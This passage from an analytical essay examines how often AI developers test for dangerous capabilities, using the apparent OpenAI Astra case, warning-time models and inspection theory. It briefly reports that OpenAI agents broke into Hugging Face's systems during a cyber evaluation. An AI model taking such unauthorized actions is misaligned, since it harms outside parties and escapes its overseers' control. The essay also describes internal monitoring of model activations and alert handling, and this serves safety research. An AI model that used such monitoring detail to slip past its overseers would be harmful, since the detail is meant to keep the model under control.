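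The Code covers development as well as release, so it is broader than a rule that requires tests only before deployment. But because each company chooses its own trigger points, the Code doesn't guarantee a maximum gap between tests during a training run.

### OpenAI's Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a general goal.

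When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It also promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and with advice from experts. Its strongest released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only at the High level.

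OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and tightened limits on the model's access to networks and tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand testing and slow development until it had the right safeguards. Some training and testing continued under the new requirements. If those requirements count as the missing safeguards, this is consistent with the promise to halt development, but OpenAI wrote them in response to the alert rather than in advance.

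OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how the company expanded its monitoring after the August 7 finding. OpenAI already required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute for the monitored work.

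The Astra finding from the August tests led directly to the new monitoring and to the pause of work that didn't meet the security requirements. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, but this broader pause had a different cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that it came after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra wasn't involved. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

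On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed Critical. The company had built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, because the model might have seen the flaws in an older benchmark during training. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-protected operating system.

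### What testing during development caught

The tests worked in that they alerted OpenAI to the danger before it released the model. OpenAI used the time to train Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to restrict access to its most advanced hacking abilities. A company that waited until just before release to test would have had to make these changes under much more pressure, or after weeks of internal use with weaker security.

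But Astra had probably already reached the Critical level when OpenAI began to suspect it, in which case the warning time was zero or negative. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm the suspicion. If Astra crossed the threshold during further training in August, the warning time could have been up to 25 days. OpenAI hasn't published test results for a series of snapshots, so outsiders can't tell when the model crossed the threshold or whether the capability jumped.

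The answer is different if we treat the High level as the alert. In February 2026, about six months before the Astra finding, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in hacking. By this measure, the company had substantial warning but had not used it to finish its rules for Critical models.

The case also shows why a test before release can be too late for some dangers. A model with Astra's abilities could do damage from inside the company if someone misuses it or it takes unauthorized actions. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was working on a framework for this.

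OpenAI does not appear to have published that new framework yet. Its *Safety* news page lists no successor to the April 2025 version among items from October 7 to November 9. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release, which suggests that the company's practice now goes beyond its formal framework.

### Should testing wait for signs of a jump?

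Critics argued in December 2025 that testing for dangerous capabilities shouldn't depend on a developer first noticing a jump. A company that runs its full tests only after it sees a material improvement can miss the kind of change those tests are meant to find.

This is a serious problem for narrow skills. Scores on general benchmarks may barely change when a model acquires the last skill it needs for an attack, just as the daily check for cloudiness in Lenski's laboratory missed the first bacteria that could eat citrate. Suppose a company's quick check flags 80 percent of dangerous changes, and its full assessment correctly identifies 95 percent of those flagged. Together they catch 76 percent. A perfect full assessment would raise this only to 80 percent, because it would never examine the changes that the quick check missed.

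Still, there are good reasons to test in response to events. A company may give a model new tools or a new round of reinforcement learning the day after a scheduled test, and it would make no sense to wait months for the next one. Scheduled tests can also waste effort on a model that hasn't changed. Some of the best tests, such as laboratory studies of biological risk or weeks of work by security experts, are too expensive to repeat for every snapshot.

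The objection is weaker when tests are triggered by an event that developers can observe without first noticing a jump in ability, such as the end of a training run or a plan to give a model internet access. The objection is strongest against rules that require someone to judge whether a change is "material" before the relevant tests begin. Google could avoid much of the problem by always running its light early warning tests after post-training, but its framework makes them optional. A maximum interval between tests would also help catch changes that neither the light tests nor an observable event had revealed.

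### Thresholds based on the rate of progress

Most capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but some developers define the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by the rate of progress. In 2024, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model that could significantly accelerate research if widely used, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 3.1 of its framework, the corresponding threshold is a model that developers have already used to accelerate AI development to substantially above its historical rate.

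OpenAI uses both kinds of threshold for Critical self-improvement. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3.

A single jump between releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose an index normally rises by $r$ points a year, and one release adds a one-off gain of $J$ points on top of this. Over a period of $W$ years that includes the jump, the measured rate divided by the normal rate is

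$$1 + \frac{J}{rW}$$

With a normal rate of 14 points a year and a one-off gain of 7, the result depends heavily on the period:

| Period measured | Apparent speed-up from one jump | Speed-up if the rate has doubled throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 1.25 times | 2 times |

A company that measured progress over three months would conclude that it had tripled, although the trend was the same before and after the jump. Anthropic's two estimates of its speed-up around Mythos Preview differed for a similar reason.

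Measuring over a longer period reduces this error but makes a real acceleration harder to notice. If the rate doubled three months ago, a measurement over the past year shows a speed-up of only 1.25 times. The harmless jump gives the same figure when measured over two years, so the company has to look at several releases after the apparent break to tell the two apart.

Google also has to establish the cause of any acceleration in research, because its threshold applies only if AI contributed. It may consider how much its own research has sped up, as well as tests of its models. This makes sense because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas attackers might put more effort than its testers into getting a model to hack. But it is difficult to separate the effect of AI assistance from the effects of better ideas, more compute and a larger staff.

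OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last for several months helps avoid mistaking one good release for an acceleration. It also delays the result, and OpenAI calls this part of its threshold a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, its models would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time they met the requirement.

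## How much warning periodic testing gives

How much warning a testing schedule gives depends on how fast capability grows, how often the developer tests, how long safeguards take to prepare and how large the safety buffer is. The model below illustrates how these four quantities combine. Its values are invented because outsiders often don't know the real ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, criticizes Google for not explaining how large its buffer is or what determines how often it tests.

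### Smooth growth

Suppose capability grows by $g$ points a year, the developer tests every $T$ years, and safeguards take $R$ years to prepare. The buffer between the alert level and the capability threshold is $B$ points. In the worst case, a model passes the alert level just after a test. By the next test it is $gT$ points above the alert level, with $B-gT$ points left before the threshold. At $g$ points a year, the warning time is

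$$W = \frac{B-gT}{g} = \frac{B}{g} - T$$

The safeguards are ready in time if $W$ is at least $R$, which means

$$B \ge g(T+R)$$

Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year is a realistic value for $g$. If $T$ and $R$ are both three months, the buffer must be at least 6.8 points, or six months of progress. The developer then gets between three and six months of warning, depending on when the model passes the alert level.

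This guarantee fails if growth speeds up. At twice the rate, a model can pass the alert level just after one test and reach the threshold by the next, so the guaranteed warning falls to zero even without a jump. Measuring the speed-up may take too long. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold of five times the baseline rate of progress, measured over at least three months. At five times 13.6 points a year, a model would cross the buffer in 37 days.

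A developer that stops training when the alert goes off needs only $B \ge gT$, or 3.4 points, because its model's capability doesn't grow while the developer prepares the safeguards, though competitors can keep training during the pause.

Maintenance engineers use a similar rule. According to Reliabilityweb, a site about equipment maintenance, inspectors should check more often than the time between a fault's first detectable sign and the failure itself, and leave enough time to act. They commonly check at half that interval, as our developer does with quarterly tests and a six-month buffer. For dangerous faults, US naval aviation also allows for inspections that miss something. If one inspection catches a fault with probability $\theta$, and $P$ is the acceptable chance that all of them miss it, the number of inspections needed is

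$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln(1-\theta)}$$

If a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and the acceptable risk is 1 percent, $n$ is 2.9, so the developer needs three tests. These have to fit into the three months not needed for safeguards, so the developer should test monthly. This assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the danger, but testers who miss an ability because they don't know how to bring it out will probably miss it again next month.

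### Adding jumps

Suppose a model is just below the alert level at one test and right afterward jumps by 5.8 points, which is how far Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend. Only one point of the buffer is left, and ordinary growth covers it in about 27 days. Tests are 91 days apart, so the model crosses the threshold about 64 days before the next one. Continuous testing would detect the jump at once and give about 27 days of warning, still far short of the three months that the safeguards need.

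With continuous testing, a jump of this size leaves too little time only if it begins between 2.4 points below the alert level and 3.4 points above it. Ordinary growth takes about five months to cross that range. An earlier jump still leaves three months after the alert, and a later one comes after the developer has had three months to prepare.

A jump larger than the buffer can take a model from below the alert level to above the threshold in one step. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A jump of that size could cross our six-month buffer, although the estimate's uncertainty range also includes much smaller jumps.

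Suppose these larger jumps are memoryless, so that one is equally likely at any moment, and that each starts below the alert level. On average, a jump falls halfway between two quarterly tests. The developer therefore finds it 46 days after the model has crossed the threshold, and never beforehand. If such jumps happen 0.5 times a year on average, the chance of at least one between two tests is

$$1-e^{-0.5\times0.25} \approx 12\%$$

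Monthly testing reduces this chance to 4 percent and the average delay to 15 days. But the chance of at least one jump during a year is 39 percent on either schedule, because testing doesn't affect when jumps happen.

### What each remedy changes

This table compares the warning from four combinations of schedule and buffer. The first two columns of results give the worst case, and the last gives the average for a jump that starts below the alert level:

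| Schedule and buffer | Smooth growth | 5.8-point jump | Jump larger than the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 6.8 points | 91 days | −64 days | −46 days |
| Monthly, 6.8 points | 152 days | −4 days | −15 days |
| Continuous, 6.8 points | 183 days | 27 days | 0 days |
| Quarterly, 12.6 points | 247 days | 91 days | −46 days |

Testing more often reduces the time a model spends above the alert level before anyone notices, but it can't provide more warning than the growth of the capability allows. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that testing snapshots taken during training gives limited assurance about the finished model if a little more training can bring a new ability.

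**A larger buffer** helps with jumps up to a certain size. To keep three months of warning after a jump of $J$ points, the developer needs $B \ge g(T+R)+J$, or 12.6 points in our example. With a buffer that large, the alert goes off for models that are about eleven months from the threshold at the normal rate, so the developer may put a lot of urgent work into models that don't yet need it.

**Preparing safeguards in advance** reduces $R$. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives examples of safeguards that could take a long time to develop, such as making it very hard to steal a model's weights or to trick the model into helping with an attack. If such safeguards took two years, the buffer would have to be 30.6 points even without jumps. An alert that early would be weak evidence of danger, so developers have to start this work before any alert.

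If a developer has safeguards ready but turns them on only after an alert, the model in our example still goes unprotected for 64 days. Safeguards that are already on protect against a jump that gives no warning, but they also burden users of harmless models.

The progress measures described earlier can **detect a coming breakout** before the score moves, but the warning may be short. Howe's alarm came when about 15 percent of the training time before the breakout remained. For an ability that appears at the end of a 90-day run, that is about two weeks, which is enough to pause training but not to prepare safeguards that take three months. Ordinary tests of the ability were no substitute, because early signs of partial ability in the same networks' outputs were almost unrelated to when the breakout came.

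### How often is often enough?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that developers can't test constantly in practice, and describes buffers measured in months or in effective compute. If a developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of $F$, and compute grows by another factor of $m$ while the developer prepares safeguards, the buffer has to be at least $F\times m$.

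The sixfold testing interval and sixfold buffer in Google DeepMind's first framework don't by themselves guarantee any preparation time. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in three months, so guaranteeing three months to prepare would require a buffer of about ninefold. The company planned to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which removes the need for the larger buffer. Tests spaced by compute automatically come sooner when compute grows faster, but a single skill can still jump between them.

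The best interval also depends on the cost of testing. Suppose each test costs $c$, an undetected dangerous model costs $k$ per year, and jumps happen at a rate of $r$ per year. Testing costs $c/T$ a year, and the average delay of $T/2$ costs $krT/2$. The total is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kr}}$$

Making the test four times as expensive therefore only doubles the best interval. The hard value to estimate is $k$, because nobody knows how much an undetected dangerous model would cost.

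*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes testing more often as a training run uses more compute. Developers would also stop training automatically if a test showed a discontinuity. When using a new algorithm, they would first train with much less compute and check whether the model was unexpectedly good. This smaller run can reveal a broad improvement, but it can miss an ability that appears only in larger runs.

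The theory of equipment inspection supports shortening the intervals between tests as training proceeds if the risk of a jump rises during training. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) calculated the best inspection schedule for equipment that is unlikely to fail at first but becomes more likely to fail with age. The first check came after 123 units of time, and the next three followed at intervals of 77, 70 and 67. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives a general condition under which the best intervals shrink over time.

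For memoryless failures, the best intervals between checks are all equal. But Kaio and Osaki found that if a check can miss a failure, the first interval should be longer than the rest, because later checks also have to detect failures that earlier ones missed.

Howe's results suggest the opposite of Hillebrandt's proposal. If an ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of its warning signal, the gap between them is longer when the signal comes later in training. A developer could test each time the step count grows by 10 percent, which means every 500 steps around step 5,000 and every 5,000 around step 50,000. But Howe's ratio comes from one ability in small networks, so developers shouldn't rely on it for other abilities.

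Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, catches every real jump, and faces the same 0.5 jumps a year:

| Frequency | Average delay | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 46 days | 0.2 | 29% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 0.6 | 55% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 2.6 | 84% |

With weekly tests, staff would soon learn that most alarms are false. Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) that companies under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. Following a quick, frequent test with a more careful one can reduce this problem, but the buffer must also cover the time the second test takes.

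*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied how quickly test results go out of date, using 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent that its company kept changing. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change seen from a software update. This estimate is imprecise and concerns ordinary reliability rather than danger, but it suggests that a quarterly result can be out of date well before the next test.

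They also found that the scores of two reviewers who worked on the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, while the agent improved by 0.53 over five months. A change of reviewers could therefore hide a real change in the agent. Their model also implies that testing has no value if the response is fixed in advance, as when a company will release an AI model on the planned date whatever the result.

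### Tests that detect danger late

So far, we have mostly assumed that a test finds any danger that is present. Bova, Di Stefano and Han drop this assumption. They place dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and take the worst danger detected as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Tests never give false alarms, and a test for a danger beyond the model's true level always fails to find it. At each level $u$, the tests have a sensitivity $r(u)$. If the true level is $y$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the chance that the tests haven't yet detected the crossing is

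$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

For instance, with a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance is 61 percent when the model is one unit past the threshold and 37 percent when it is two units past.

They illustrated this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. The strong tests were four times as sensitive as the weak ones. In a second scenario, both sets became very insensitive above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests:

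| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay in the last row is shorter than in the second row only because it excludes the 40 percent of cases in which nobody detects the crossing. Testing can therefore be poor even when the average delay is short.

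Bova and colleagues also simulated how to divide a limited testing budget. If evaluators tested only for dangers close to the current level, they increasingly underestimated new models. If they tested only around the threshold, they saw no trend leading up to it and had less reason to prepare. The researchers recommend splitting the budget between the two. They did not fit the model to real evaluations, because the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate, so their results explain how delays arise but can't be used to estimate how long delays are today.

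*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates periodic testing using real data on AI performance and testing costs. It assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months and that tasks twice as long cost twice as much to test. A full evaluation covers tasks on which a model succeeds between 10 and 90 percent of the time. If the budget is too small, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, a simulated model attempts a random selection of the remaining tasks. The threshold is a 50 percent time horizon of about two weeks, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length.

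Dropping the hardest tasks caused long delays when evaluators used a weighted score, which gives more credit for harder tasks. An invented example shows why. Suppose there are five tasks, which take a person about 3, 6, 12, 24 and 49 days and are worth 18 to 22 points. A model at a 12-day threshold succeeds on them 88, 73, 50, 27 and 12 percent of the time, for an expected score of 48. Evaluators make 48 the alert score and then remove the most expensive tasks:

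| Tasks kept | Share of full cost | Score at the threshold | Delay before the score reaches 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 48 | None |
| Four easiest | 48% | 45 | About 1 month |
| Three easiest | 23% | 40 | 6 to 7 months |
| Two easiest | 10% | 30 | Never |

With only two tasks left, even a perfect model scores 37. In Bova's simulation too, evaluators with smaller budgets were more likely to never detect the crossing.

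METR's time-horizon method avoided these delays, even with large budget cuts, because its fitted curve can estimate performance on long tasks from shorter ones. But Bova's simulation assumes that success rates follow such a curve. If a model suddenly gains a skill that only the hardest tasks require, results on easier tasks may not show it.

Some very hard tests are worth keeping as a backstop in case capability grows quickly. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that evaluators could realistically run. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, but evaluators can also design cheaper tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval.

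### When danger requires several abilities

A danger can appear suddenly while average performance improves smoothly, because an attack may require several abilities at once. Suppose an attack needs five abilities, and a model is 95 percent reliable at four of them but only 5 percent reliable at the fifth. If success at each is independent of the others, the model completes the attack about 4 percent of the time. Once the fifth ability also reaches 95 percent, the success rate rises to about 77 percent. The same improvement raises the average across these five abilities and 95 unrelated ones by less than one point.

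*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied this effect in diffusion models, a type of image generator, and described it with a simple formula. If each ability has a chance $p$ of appearing at each step, the chance that a model has all $n$ by step $t$ is

$$P(n) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, the chance of having one particular ability rises from 10 to 90 percent between about steps 11 and 229. The chance of having all ten abilities makes the same rise between about steps 157 and 454. Requiring more abilities makes the quiet period much longer but doesn't make the rise faster. In a particular model, the danger appears abruptly when the model gains the last missing ability.

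Testing the parts separately can give earlier warning, because the developer can set the safety buffer by the number of abilities still missing instead of by points on a scale. Suppose each missing ability arrives at a memoryless rate of once a year, and safeguards take three months to prepare. If the alert goes off when one ability is missing, the chance that it arrives before the safeguards are ready is 22 percent. If the alert goes off when two are missing, the chance that both arrive before then is only 5 percent.

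The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over, shows how partial results can help. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so an alert at 24 steps could have gone off with Opus 4.6, before any model completed the attack. But Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so even this alert might not have left enough time for safeguards that take three months.

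Such alerts require evaluators to know which abilities the danger depends on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that developers could predict a combined ability if they had an accurate list of its parts and each part improved predictably. For many important abilities, though, they probably won't have such a list. An alert may come too early if the list omits the one ability a model still lacks, or too late if it includes an ability that an attacker doesn't need.
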